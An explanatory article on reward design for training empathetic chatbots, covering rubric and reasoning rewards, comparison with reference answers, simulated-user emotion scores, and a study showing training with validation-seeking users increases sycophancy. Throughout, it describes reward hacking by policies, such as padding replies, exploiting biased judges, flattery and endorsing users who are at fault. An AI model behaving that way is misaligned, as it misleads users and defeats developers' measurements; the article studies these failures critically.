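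A policy can also exploit an adaptive rubric in a way it can't exploit a fixed one, because its replies influence what the user says next and therefore which criteria apply. If stock reassurance easily satisfies the criteria for a distressed user, a policy could get more reward by keeping the user distressed than by helping them move on. Nothing in the results suggests that CARE's policies learned to do this, but developers using such a reward for long conversations should check for it.

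### Rewarding the reasoning behind a reply

Criteria can also apply to the reasoning a policy writes before its reply. In PEER, Wang and colleagues reward three steps before each reply: analyzing the conversation, reading the user's emotional state (from the text and sometimes a photograph) and choosing a strategy. Their reward model gives 0.5 points for each step it rates as correct, 0.5 points if the reply is at least as good as a reference answer, and 1 point if all parts are present.

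When separate judges score the reasoning steps and the reply, their scores can favor contradictory behavior. The first judge may reward steps that correctly identify the user's need for soothing, while the second gives its highest score to a reply full of practical advice. PEER's reward model therefore scores the steps first, then scores the reply in light of them. When GPT-4o was used to check 1,000 samples, this model produced fewer such contradictions than two separate judges.

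The joint model was also more accurate than the separate judges, but most of the improvement in judging final replies came from additional training data. Trained on the same data, the joint model judged the final reply correctly 53.8 percent of the time, against 51.1 percent for a separate judge that chose from four verdicts. Adding dialogues that GPT-4o had rewritten to suit different personalities raised the joint model's accuracy to 62.2 percent.

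Even then, the model often accepted faulty reasoning. On test data, it caught 67 percent of wrong conversation analyses, 43 percent of wrong strategies and 30 percent of wrong readings of the user's emotions. If the same rates held in training, a policy that misread the user's emotional state would usually still earn the half point.

The weights can also make the reward favor the response that is worse for the user. Three correct steps followed by a losing reply earn 2.5 points, including the point for completeness, while one correct step followed by a winning reply earns 2.0. The second response is better for the user with the dismissed idea, who would normally see only the reply.

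PEER's policy still improved greatly with this reward, even before Wang and colleagues added their penalty for repetition. Its average score on the benchmark ESC-Eval rose from 73.96 after imitation training to 86.56, and the final emotion score of simulated users on another benchmark, SAGE, rose from 25.96 to 73.50. None of the three policies they compare was trained on the quality of the reply alone, so the contribution of the rewards for reasoning is unknown.

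### Adding scores or multiplying them

PEER adds its scores, so good reasoning can make up for a bad reply. Multiplying them prevents this. Zhang and colleagues did so in the Echo-N1 project, though in training the judge of empathy and not the companion chatbot itself. For each verdict, the judge earns

R = process score × correctness

where the process score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many of the key reasoning steps appear and on whether the output follows instructions. Correctness is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.

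Suppose the judge produces four outputs for the same pair of replies. The earlier GRPO formula gives each output's advantage. Zhang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages the same way.

| Verdict | Process score | Sum | Advantage with sum | Product | Advantage with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.39 | 0.9 | +1.69 |
| Right | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.25 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
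| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0 | −0.74 |

Training with the sum reinforces the lucky guess in the second row, while training with the product makes that output less likely. The difference is larger on a hard pair where all four verdicts are wrong. The sum would then reinforce the best-argued mistakes, teaching the judge to be persuasive whether or not it is right. The product gives every output zero, so the judge learns nothing from that pair. Zhang and colleagues accept this sparser signal in order to get a more accurate one.

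Zhang and colleagues chose the product so that the judge earns reward only when its reasoning is sound and its verdict is correct. They argue that this keeps the judge from guessing or from improving only its style. Their argument is about training a judge, so it doesn't directly show whether a companion chatbot trained with a product reward would hack its reward less.

The judge's task is easier to protect in this way because each training pair has a label for the better reply. The correctness score can rule out a bad verdict because it doesn't depend on another model's judgment during training. There is no such label when training a policy to comfort users. If a process judge and an empathy judge both score flattery highly, multiplying their scores still gives a flattering reply a high reward.

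Multiplication can still help with a failure that the developers anticipated and included in the rubric. In the invented rubric above, a reply that meets the three wanted criteria but insults the colleagues earns 0.8. If the insult multiplied the whole reward by zero, the reply would earn nothing. The verifier would then have to be more reliable, because if it mistook "they may have been in a hurry" for an insult, a good reply would lose its entire reward instead of a fifth of it.

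## Does it help to compare replies with a reference answer and reward only a win?

Developers can turn the same judge's output into a reward in three ways. They can use its score for the policy's reply directly, such as 7.6 points. They can use the probability that the reply beats a reference answer, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Or they can give 1 point if the reply beats the reference and 0 if it loses. None of these makes the judge more accurate, but they differ in how much a policy gains by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

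Echo-N1's empathy reward uses wins and losses. Zhang and colleagues define it as

r = 1 if p(y ∈ S | x, h) > p(a ∈ S | x, h), and 0 otherwise

Here y is the policy's reply, a is the reference answer, x is the user's latest message and h is the conversation before it. S is the set of ideal empathetic replies at this point, and p is the judge's estimate that a reply belongs to that set. In practice, the judge reads both replies and picks the better one.

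The team chose Gemini 2.5 Pro replies graded 3 out of 5 as references, so the policy had to beat a middling answer. To filter out conversations that were too easy, the team sampled several replies from the policy for each conversation and had a reward model compare them with the reference. It dropped the conversation if the policy's scores were consistently high. The remaining references stayed fixed throughout training.

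### The same four replies under different rewards

Suppose a policy writes four replies to the user whose colleagues dismissed an idea. The replies have a true quality of 7, 6, 5 and 4 points, and are 60, 120, 300 and 600 tokens long. The judge assesses quality correctly but adds 0.01 points per token, so its scores are 7.6, 7.2, 8.0 and 10.0. The table shows the advantage that GRPO would give each reply under different rewards. The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula.

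| Reward | Quality 7, 60 tokens | Quality 6, 120 tokens | Quality 5, 300 tokens | Quality 4, 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | −0.56 | −0.93 | −0.19 | +1.67 |
| Probability of beating a reference scored 6.3 | −0.45 | −1.22 | +0.16 | +1.51 |
| Win or loss, reference scored 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win or loss, reference scored 7.4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Win or loss, reference scored 9.0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

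With the absolute score, training reinforces the worst reply most. If the reference is so weak that all four replies beat it, the policy learns nothing from them. If the reference is strong, only the worst reply wins. With a reference in between, the best reply wins, but so do the two longest. Since the judge scores the worst reply highest, no reference can make the best reply win and the worst one lose.

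The win-or-loss reward does limit the gain from extra padding. Padding the longest reply from 600 to 2,000 tokens would add 14 points to its absolute score. But once a reply wins, more padding adds nothing to the win-or-loss reward and almost nothing to the probability reward. A policy can still learn to pad its replies until they win.

The reference matters only because of this limit. Simply subtracting the reference's score from every reply's score would have no effect in GRPO, because the group's average would fall by the same amount, leaving the advantages unchanged. Against the weak reference, the four probabilities are 0.79, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.98, which are much closer together than the original scores. But GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which spreads them out again, so the advantages end up close to those from the absolute score.

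### Evidence that a limit delays hacking

Zhang and colleagues tested these rewards with WorldPM, the scalar reward model that favored long replies. Hacking began at around 3,000 samples when they used its raw score, and at around 4,000 when they used the probability of beating a reference. Giving a plain win or loss delayed it further. The comparisons only delayed hacking, and WorldPM remained biased toward long replies throughout.

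The coarser scale therefore worked better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a win or loss is closer to how people judge replies, since users can often say which of two answers is better but can rarely give a probability. A win-or-loss reward also discards the judge's margin. With a judge like WorldPM, much of that margin probably reflected length, so the policy lost little useful information.

The test can't show that the reference itself helped, because introducing it also turned an unlimited score into a probability, and that limit alone may explain the delay. The references also differed from those used for Echo-N1. They were the high-scoring replies from the judge's training data, and these replies tended to be long, so a policy that relied on length had to write even longer ones to win.

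A more detailed comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from the limit on the reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on several versions of the same reward. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), rewards a reply according to the probability that it beats one from the policy's starting model. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy, trained for one pass through the data, with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. A policy that had learned nothing would win 50 percent of the time.

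| Reward | Win rate, corrected for length | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest seen so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Logarithm of the probability of beating a strong reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 |

The rescaled score used no reference answer and did almost as well as PAR. The logarithmic version used reference scores, but on the test set the proxy reward still rose while the win rate fell. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero but has no lower limit, so very poor replies can still produce extreme rewards. Using a reference is evidently not enough if the reward isn't well bounded.

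Fu and colleagues also checked whether people agreed with the automatic judge. Two members of the team compared 200 pairs of replies from a second set of PAR runs and preferred the policy's reply in 70.0 and 71.5 percent of cases, while GPT-5-nano preferred it in 68.5 percent. This makes it unlikely that the policy had merely learned to score well with the automatic judge, though both raters had helped develop the method.

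PAR hardly improved the best checkpoint of each run. It mainly kept the policy near its best for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's reward-predicting model, which becomes unstable when rewards are very large and which GRPO lacks. Another reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which partly reverses the compression, as in the four-reply example. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training with the unchanged score never collapsed, so PAR had less to prevent.

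One of their variants also suggests that a sharper threshold isn't always safer. Its reward stayed low until a reply beat the reference by about 3 points, then rose steeply to its maximum. The policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. This resembles the effect of setting the threshold too high, although the reward wasn't a simple win or loss against the reference.

### A ladder of references

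When a win-or-loss reward depends on a single reference, one random mistake by the judge changes a reply's reward from 0 to 1 or the reverse. *Tournament Style RL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, replaces it with a small set of references that covers a range of quality. The researchers collect and rank these references before training. The judge then compares each new reply with every reference, and the reply's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

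With the three invented references from the table (scored 6.3, 7.4 and 9.0), the four replies would win two thirds, one third, two thirds and all of their comparisons. Their advantages would be 0, −1.41, 0 and +1.41. Using all three references produces a learning signal where the weakest alone gave none, and a single mistaken verdict now changes a reward by only 1/3. But the worst reply still gets the highest reward. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over several comparisons, whereas a preference for length favors the longer reply in all of them.

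The method produced clearly better results than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two different models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. This matters because a policy that had only learned to exploit the automatic judge should not have done better with people. The paper lists supportive advice, along with stories, jokes and web pages, as an example of a task with no single correct answer. The better outputs could still come from a less noisy reward as well as from less hacking.

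Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, explain why the probability of a win can be a poor reward when the judge is a generative reward model. Once the judge has written out an argument for one reply, it is often almost certain of its verdict. It may put the probability at 0.99 whether the reply was much better or only slightly better. The number then reflects the judge's confidence more than the difference in quality. They tested alternatives by training an 8-billion-parameter policy to reason before answering, with the following results on AlpacaEval 2:

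| Reward | 3B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a scalar reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative judge's probability of beating one reference | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Number of wins over fixed references | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Number of wins over other replies in the group | 36.4 | 38.7 |

With the smaller judge, the probability reward was barely better than the scalar model's score. Counting wins did much better with both judges. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting, because the references also differed. The single reference was the current policy's most likely reply, so it changed during training, while the fixed references came from a model that did not change.

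Comparing each reply with eight or sixteen references brought substantial gains, but using 256 brought no further improvement and sometimes slightly worse results, possibly because many of the references were alike. When the 8B judge voted eight times on each comparison with a fixed reference, the score rose from 39.4 to 41.3. Like the ladder, voting reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent preference for flattery. Wang and colleagues used automatic graders to measure the quality of finished policies, so their results don't show whether hacking started later.

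### Ranking replies against each other

Developers can also compare the replies in a group with each other instead of with a reference. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) shuffles the replies into small groups, has a judge choose which replies advance, and repeats the whole tournament several times. *ArenaRL* (2026) compares five tournament formats and finds that a seeded knockout balances accuracy and computation well. Its tasks are travel planning, web research and open-ended writing.

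The most direct evidence that comparisons reduce hacking comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image model with a reward model that scored each image separately. The reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160 and the colors became heavily oversaturated. Training on the outcomes of comparisons between images avoided this decline. According to the paper, the decline happened because scores within a group were often nearly identical, and GRPO turned the tiny differences between them into large advantages.

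However, ranking does not correct a judge's bias. If the biased judge ranks the four replies about the dismissed idea, and the rewards are evenly spaced, the advantages are −0.45, −1.34, +0.45 and +1.34. The worst reply gets less reinforcement than under the absolute score, but still more than the other three. A full ranking also orders replies that are equally good, so a small preference for flattery could determine the whole order.

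*RankBuffer* (2026) nevertheless found that finer ranking produced better policies. It keeps an ordered list of earlier replies to each prompt, and a judge places each new reply on this list. If several replies fall between the same two entries, the judge ranks them against each other. The worst reply in the group gets a reward of −1, the best gets +1, and the others are evenly spaced between them.

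Across four benchmarks, this method averaged 57.27 points, compared with about 53.4 for the best method that scored each reply separately. Skipping the second step and treating replies in the same interval as tied lowered the average to 54.34. This seems to contradict Echo-N1's finding that discarding detail helped.

Zhang and colleagues measured when a policy began to exploit a judge with a known bias toward length, whereas *RankBuffer* measured final benchmark scores. In *RankBuffer*, the same model supplied the reward and graded all four benchmarks, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model could also have scored higher on the benchmarks. Fine distinctions in a judge's scores probably help when they mostly reflect quality and do harm when they mostly reflect a bias, so neither a coarse nor a fine scale is better for every judge.

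Ranking replies within the group also makes the reward curve useless for monitoring. With rewards spaced evenly from −1 to +1, the average is zero at every step, whether the replies are improving or getting worse. Comparing replies with a fixed reference gives a win rate that can rise, though the win rate can't show whether the judge is right about the wins.

### References that are too easy or too hard

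A policy learns nothing from a win-or-loss reward when all the replies in a group win or all lose. Suppose it writes eight replies to each prompt. If each reply has an independent 50 percent chance of beating the reference, 99 percent of groups contain both a win and a loss. At a 95 percent chance, only 34 percent do, and at 99 percent, only 8 percent, so most of the judge's comparisons are wasted. Echo-N1 removed easy conversations before training, but others will become easy as the policy improves.

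*Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses comparisons only to break ties. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model on science and mathematics problems with a checkable reward. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, a judge compares every pair, and each answer's share of wins becomes its reward. The advantage over training on the checkable reward alone grew steadily during the run. As the policy improved, more groups contained only correct answers, so there were more ties to break.

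Breaking ties is riskier in emotional conversation than in mathematics. In a mathematics problem, the checkable reward has already established that the tied answers are all right or all wrong, so the judge only compares the quality of their arguments. For comforting replies, the same judge would decide both which replies beat the reference and which one wins the tie-break. If four replies have all won by being long, comparing them with each other restores the incentive to write the longest one. Echo-N1's reward may protect against hacking partly because a policy that beats the reference every time stops learning from that conversation.

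A very strong reference causes a different problem. If only one reply in a group of eight wins, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. This is useful if the winner is unusually perceptive. But if ordinary good replies can't beat the reference, the winner may have won by exploiting the judge, and training then strongly reinforces that reply. A mid-rated reference lowers this risk because good replies can beat it without exploiting the judge.

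Developers could replace references as the policy improves. In *RankBuffer*, each prompt started with four references from a public collection of ranked replies and had an average of about 7.5 after four passes through the data. After the first pass, 71 percent of the replies in the top tenth of the quality scale were ones that the policy had written and the judge had placed above all existing references. That share rose to 82 percent after the fourth pass.

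Updating the list had mixed results. With references from the public collection, the average benchmark score was 57.27 with continued updates and 55.01 when the researchers froze the list after the first pass. With references that the policy had written at the start, freezing worked better, at 56.54 against 55.34. Updates could also escalate flattery, which these scores may not reveal. If the judge places a flattering reply at the top of the list, later replies may have to flatter the user even more to beat it. Fixed references avoid this escalation, but most replies eventually beat them.

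### Inheriting the reference's taste

The choice of references also affects what kind of reply the policy learns to write. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both Echo-N1's references and the replies used to train its empathy judge. Suppose Gemini's usual answer to the user with the dismissed idea is two warm paragraphs and some advice. A policy can win by writing a slightly warmer version with better advice. A short reply asking whether the user wants to vent or to plan the next meeting might help more, but it will lose if the judge has learned to prefer replies like Gemini's. Using a mid-rated reply as the reference makes winning easier but doesn't change what the judge prefers. *RankBuffer* likewise warns that policies trained on a model's feedback may inherit that model's systematic biases.

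A judge can also use a reference answer as a guide rather than as the answer to beat. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges a high-quality answer to consult while evaluating other replies. Answers from leading models made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and answers written by people could improve strong judges too. For emotional conversation, a developer might show the judge how an experienced counselor replied to the same message, which could help it recognize tact it would otherwise overlook.

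But the counselor's reply is also suited to a particular person. If that person is expressive, the reply may lead the judge to undervalue the restraint that a guarded user needs. The same mismatch can occur when the reference is an opponent, because a reply that suits the guarded user then has to beat one that suits somebody else. Echo-N1's judge can avoid this only if it infers the user's preferences correctly.

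## Can a simulated user's emotion score serve as a reliable reward?

A reference answer can show which of two replies a judge prefers, but not how the user would have responded to either. A user simulator continues the conversation, so a reply that sounds kind but annoys the simulated user can lower the reward. In Tencent's RLVER (Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Emotion Rewards) project, Wang and colleagues rewarded the policy according to how the simulated user felt at the end of a whole conversation. Some models in that project settled on stock reassurance.

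### From a character profile to a reward

The simulator comes from SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), a framework for testing the social skills of finished models. A language model first writes a profile for each simulated user, with a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that the user may hint at but not reveal. The eight possible intentions include wanting to be listened to, wanting an analysis of the problem and wanting to hear that they are not at fault. The profile also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the user's emotion.

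After each reply from the policy, a language model playing the user produces five things in order:

1. a description of what the reply is trying to express
2. an assessment of whether it fits the user's goal and hidden intention
3. the user's thoughts at that moment
4. the user's feelings about the reply
5. a change in emotion between −10 and +10

The system adds this change to a running score between 0 and 100. The new score puts the user in one of five moods, which sets the tone of their next message. At 100, the user can thank the policy and say goodbye. The conversation also ends if the score falls too low or after a fixed number of turns. The reward is

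r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the final emotion score. Suppose the user whose colleagues dismissed an idea starts at 50, and three replies change the score by +6, −4 and +9. The score ends at 61, so the whole conversation earns 0.61.

### A score that can be traced but not checked

Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because each change to the score follows a set procedure and comes with written reasons. The changes are added exactly, but each one is a language model's opinion, and there is no known result to compare the score with, as there is in mathematics. A reader can check whether the reasons fit the user's profile, but not whether a real person with that profile would have felt the same. The simulator is therefore a generative judge that also plays the user, and in the Echo-N1 project, Gemini mistook broken text for human emotion even though it wrote out its reasoning.

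Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that the score correlates strongly with ratings of empathy and with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological questionnaire about relationship quality. They do not say who filled in the questionnaire. If a language model did, its answers would not show how people feel. A correlation on ordinary conversations also wouldn't show that the score stays accurate while a policy is trained to maximize it.

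Even a perfect emotion score would measure only how users feel at the end of the conversation. The user whose idea was dismissed might leave delighted and present the same weak proposal again the next day.

### Large gains, and a stricter simulator that taught less

RLVER worked very well by its own measure. The best version of Qwen2.5-7B raised its score from 13.3 to 79.2 on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses SAGE's simulated users. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. Training did little harm to the model's other abilities, with accuracy on a set of mathematics problems falling from 77.8 to 76.6 percent.

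The model nearly matched Gemini only in the kind of conversation it was trained on. In everyday chat, which was not part of its training, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, while Gemini scored 83.3.

Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator, whose user reveals less and responds well only when the policy meets its hidden need. Their ordinary simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply does not address its goal. On the same set of test replies, the ordinary user's emotion rose 52.4 percent of the time, while the stricter user's rose 33.1 percent of the time. The table gives the results of training with each simulator.

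| User in training | Plans before replying | Score with ordinary users | Score with stricter users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | no | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter | yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Stricter | no | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the stricter user produced worse models, even when they were tested with stricter users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a demanding, reserved user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from, much as a policy learns nothing from being compared with a reference answer it can never beat. The stricter simulator is in theory the more precise reward because it gives vague encouragement lower scores, but the policy also has to be able to earn the reward. Developers may be tempted to choose a more generous simulator because it produces better scores.

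### Empathy or the simulator's taste

Besides reply length, Wang and colleagues cite the policy's choice of strategies as evidence that it learned empathy and did not hack the reward. Praise and what they call deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. For each strategy, they calculated the average change in the emotion score after replies that used it. Praise and deep empathy lowered the score early in training and raised it later, which they take as a sign that the policy had learned to use them well.

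This argument is circular because it measures a strategy's success by the same emotion score that the policy was trained to raise. The results would look the same if the policy had only learned which compliments the simulator overrates. Wang and colleagues describe advice as a low-effort shortcut that the reward discourages, but praising someone takes no more effort than advising them. Their category of deep empathy is also broad. It includes claims of personal experience that support the user's view and stories about the supporter's own life, which a language model would have to invent.

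The evaluation has a similar weakness. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, and it also labeled the strategies. The policies were therefore tested on new scenarios, but with a simulator that had the same preferences as in training. A language model also graded the policies on five skills, such as insight into the user's problem, and found improvements in all of them. These grades are somewhat more independent because they do not come from the emotion score, but they still involve no human users.

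### Separating the actor from the judge

Echo-N1 criticizes SAGE for using the same model to write the user's lines and score the conversation. A scoring mistake can then reinforce itself. If the model wrongly rates a reply as having cheered the user up, it writes a cheerful message as the user, and that message becomes evidence for a higher score on the next turn.

Zhang and colleagues therefore split their own test among three agents. An actor plays the user without knowing the scoring criteria. A director knows the whole plot and the current score, and can introduce a memory or tell the actor to become more defensive. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first looks for evidence of progress or harm in each reply, then matches that evidence to descriptions of behavior with fixed point values.

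The test treats the user's distress as a position in a space with three dimensions: understanding the situation differently, feeling emotionally understood and becoming able to act. The origin represents psychological balance, and each reply moves the user in some direction. Suppose a user starts at (−6, −8, 0), needing a new understanding of the situation and emotional support but no encouragement to act. A reply that moves the user by (3, 4, 0) leads straight toward the origin and contributes 5 units of what the team calls effective energy. A reply that moves the user by (0, 0, 5) is just as strong but contributes nothing, because the movement is at a right angle to the direction of the origin.

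To succeed, a model must accumulate enough effective energy and either bring the user close to the origin or keep its replies pointing in the right direction on average. This comes closer to measuring help than a report of the user's mood does, since a pleasing reply that changes nothing about the problem can score poorly. But a language model still has to infer the user's needs and judge which replies meet them.

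Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of the 30 scenarios, which lasted 12 to 45 turns each. Doubao 1.5 Character, a much larger commercial model, succeeded in 4. Although the actor and judge were separate, the judge was not independent of Echo-N1, because Gemini had also shaped Echo-N1's training data. The team used the three-agent system only for evaluation, so it is untested whether the system would resist hacking better than SAGE as a source of reward.

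In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did use separate models in training. They argue that criteria written by experts can reward stock sympathy that doesn't move the user, and that the user's next message is better evidence. In their method, RAPO, the policy writes several replies to the same message and a simulator writes the user's reaction to each. A generative reward model then reads all the replies and reactions together, ranks them and writes a critique of each. They train the policy with GRPO, using scores based on the ranking.

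RAPO also trains the policy on the critique of the worst reply. The policy recomputes the probability of each word in that reply with the user's reaction and the critique added to its context. Training then moves the probabilities it gives from the conversation alone toward these revised ones. If the critique is that advice came too early, the policy can learn to make advice less likely at that point, whereas a low score alone would not identify the mistake.

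Ye and colleagues report that RAPO beat GRPO by 12.4 percent when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on EmoHarbor, a benchmark with simulated users. Part of this lead arose because GRPO made the model slightly worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model scored 2.10 before training, 2.02 after GRPO and 2.27 after RAPO. The part of the score that measures improvement in the user's mood rose from 1.21 to 1.26, a small gain for a method built around users' reactions.

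### Credit for single turns

RLVER's final emotion score covers a whole conversation, so it does not show which reply helped. If a conversation ends well despite a tactless second reply, training can reinforce that reply along with the rest. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator's updates after each turn to address this.

EIBench has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios of four kinds: supporting a distressed user, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after the model's mistake, and building rapport with a stranger. The simulator scores the user's negative emotion and their relationship with the model, both from 0 to 100. Each scenario has its own targets for success and failure. Suppose negative emotion falls from 70 to 46 with a success target of 30, which is 60 percent of the way, and the relationship score rises from 40 to 60 with a success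 target of 80, which is 50 percent of the way. The outcome is the average, 0.55, which EIBench reports as +55. A score of −100 means complete failure.

The training method first computes the usual GRPO advantage from this outcome and then adjusts it for each turn:

r_turn = ½ · (−Δa/100) + ½ · (Δt/100)

A_turn = A_outcome + α · (r_turn − average r_turn in the conversation)

Here Δa and Δt are the changes after the policy's reply, and α is 15. Suppose three turns have values of 0.06, −0.02 and 0.02, and the whole conversation has an advantage of +0.5. The average value is 0.02, so the turns receive advantages of +1.1, −0.1 and +0.5. Training slightly discourages the second reply even though the conversation went well.

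Subtracting the average makes the adjustments add up to zero, so they only redistribute credit within the conversation. With Qwen3-8B, the full method scored +22.4 on EIBench, compared with +10.0 without the subtraction and −4.9 without any credit for single turns. Zhu and colleagues also kept the standard deviation in GRPO's formula from falling below 0.1, so that tiny differences between conversations could not produce large advantages. Without this floor, the score was +14.4.

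These comparisons show that the policy learned more efficiently, but not that it became less likely to hack. More detailed feedback could also help a policy find the simulator's weaknesses faster. Testing with a second simulator is more informative. Qwen3-Max played the user in training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so only in testing.

| Policy | Score with Qwen3-Max, before and after training | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, before and after training |
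|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −22.4 → +22.4 | −23.7 → +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.4 → +28.7 | +5.8 → +18.9 |

The smaller policy gained about 90 percent as much with the unseen simulator as with the training simulator, while the larger policy gained only about half as much. The smaller policy's scores differed most between simulators in rapport-building and support, where success depends on what each simulator rates as warm or comforting. Both policies also improved on SAGE and EQBench3, which use other models as user or judge, so they did not learn only Qwen3-Max's preferences. But with only one simulator, as in RLVER's default setup, nobody can tell how much of a gain is specific to that simulator.

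Simulated users also give higher scores to the model they run on. Among 15 models, Qwen3-Max ranked third when it simulated the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the simulator and tenth with Qwen3-Max.

### Checking simulators against people

Zhu and colleagues also compared their simulators with human judgment. Annotators talked to two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better, producing more than 4,000 comparisons. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulator's, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

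This suggests that simulators can distinguish good models from poor ones. However, people ranked Gemini 3 Flash second, while the simulators placed it eighth and tenth. In sampled conversations, Gemini models often used phrases that put the model and the user on the same side, and the annotators seemed to value this more than the simulators did. The annotators chose between models in an assigned scenario and did not report their own emotions turn by turn, so the comparison can't show whether a simulated rise of 8 points matches any change a distressed person would feel. The published ranking doesn't include the policies trained on the simulator's scores, for which agreement with people matters most.

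Another problem is that the score does not measure whether the model held a boundary, even in scenarios about holding one. All 15 models scored below zero on these scenarios, meaning that the simulated user ended up angrier or less trusting. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter policy from −21.4 to +0.2. But because the score depends only on the user's emotion and the relationship, a policy could earn points by giving in, unless the user's profile prevents it.

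### Users who want to hear that they are right

Some users want agreement more than candor. To test how such users affect training, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on RLVER's profiles and varied from 0 to 50 percent the share of simulated users who secretly wanted validation. They put the share in RLVER's own mix at 24.6 percent, which matches the combined share of users who want to hear that they are not at fault (66 of 500) and users who want praise for specific actions (57 of 500).

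For the test, the Tsinghua researchers took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had found half of the posters at fault. Two language models checked whether each reply told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. The models' labels agreed well with two human annotators' labels on a sample of 150 replies. The community's verdict can be mistaken, but it does not depend on the simulator, so it provides an outside check that emotional conversation usually lacks.

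Before training, the policy endorsed 34 percent of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34 to 36 percent. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users raised this figure by about 3 points according to one judge and 4 according to the other.

The policy might have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have become readier to endorse everyone. The researchers separated these possibilities with two measures from signal-detection theory:

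d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of not-at-fault posters the policy endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the policy distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses people more readily. Before training, H was 61 percent and F was 34 percent, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07.

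Raising the share of validation-seeking users from 0 to 50 percent lowered the decision criterion c by 0.46, while sensitivity d′ rose slightly, by 0.12. Applied to the starting values, these changes bring the hit rate H to about 79 percent and the false-alarm rate F to about 49 percent. The policy could still tell the two groups apart, but it took a poster's side more readily.

This lower bar also affected people who wanted the truth. Training with validation-seeking users raised endorsement of posters at fault by 11 points even when the posters asked to be told if they were in the wrong, compared with 13 points when they made no request. A user who asks for an honest opinion about the dismissed idea might therefore get the same reassurance as one who only wants support.

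The policy seems to have averaged over users it could not tell apart. A user's first message revealed little about their hidden intention, and the policy rarely challenged the user, so training had few chances to reinforce a challenge. During training, endorsement rose from 71 to 92 percent even among users who wanted to reflect on or analyze what had happened. Giving the policy each user's goal did not solve the problem. With the goals, it endorsed at least 96 percent of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than before training.

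The result also suggests that separating the actor from the judge won't fully solve the problem. In one set of runs, the researchers replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that saw neither the user's profile nor the score. Among posters at fault who asked for honesty, raising the share of validation-seeking users from zero to 50 percent still increased endorsement by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The rater could read the user's messages, and pleased users probably made the policy's replies look better. RAPO's reward model also reads simulated reactions, so it might have the same bias.

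A developer could easily miss this change. EQBench3 scores showed no relation to the share of validation-seeking users, and the Qwen models' scores on a standard sycophancy test hardly changed. The researchers also compared six published models trained for empathy with the models they started from. Five, including three from RLVER, were more likely to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty, though differences in data and training method may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues mention another audit, *Can You Break RLVER?* (2026), which examines validation manipulation but not whether the model endorses users who are at fault.

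Removing simulated users who seek validation kept the Qwen model from endorsing more of the posters at fault, but it still endorsed about a third of them, as it had before training. Penalizing endorsement was less dependable, because the same penalty reduced endorsement in some runs and increased it in others. The paper recommends that developers report the mix of simulated users and suggests adding users who reward being challenged. The experiments used a single family of simulators and single replies to Reddit posts, so the size of the effect may differ for real users and longer conversations.

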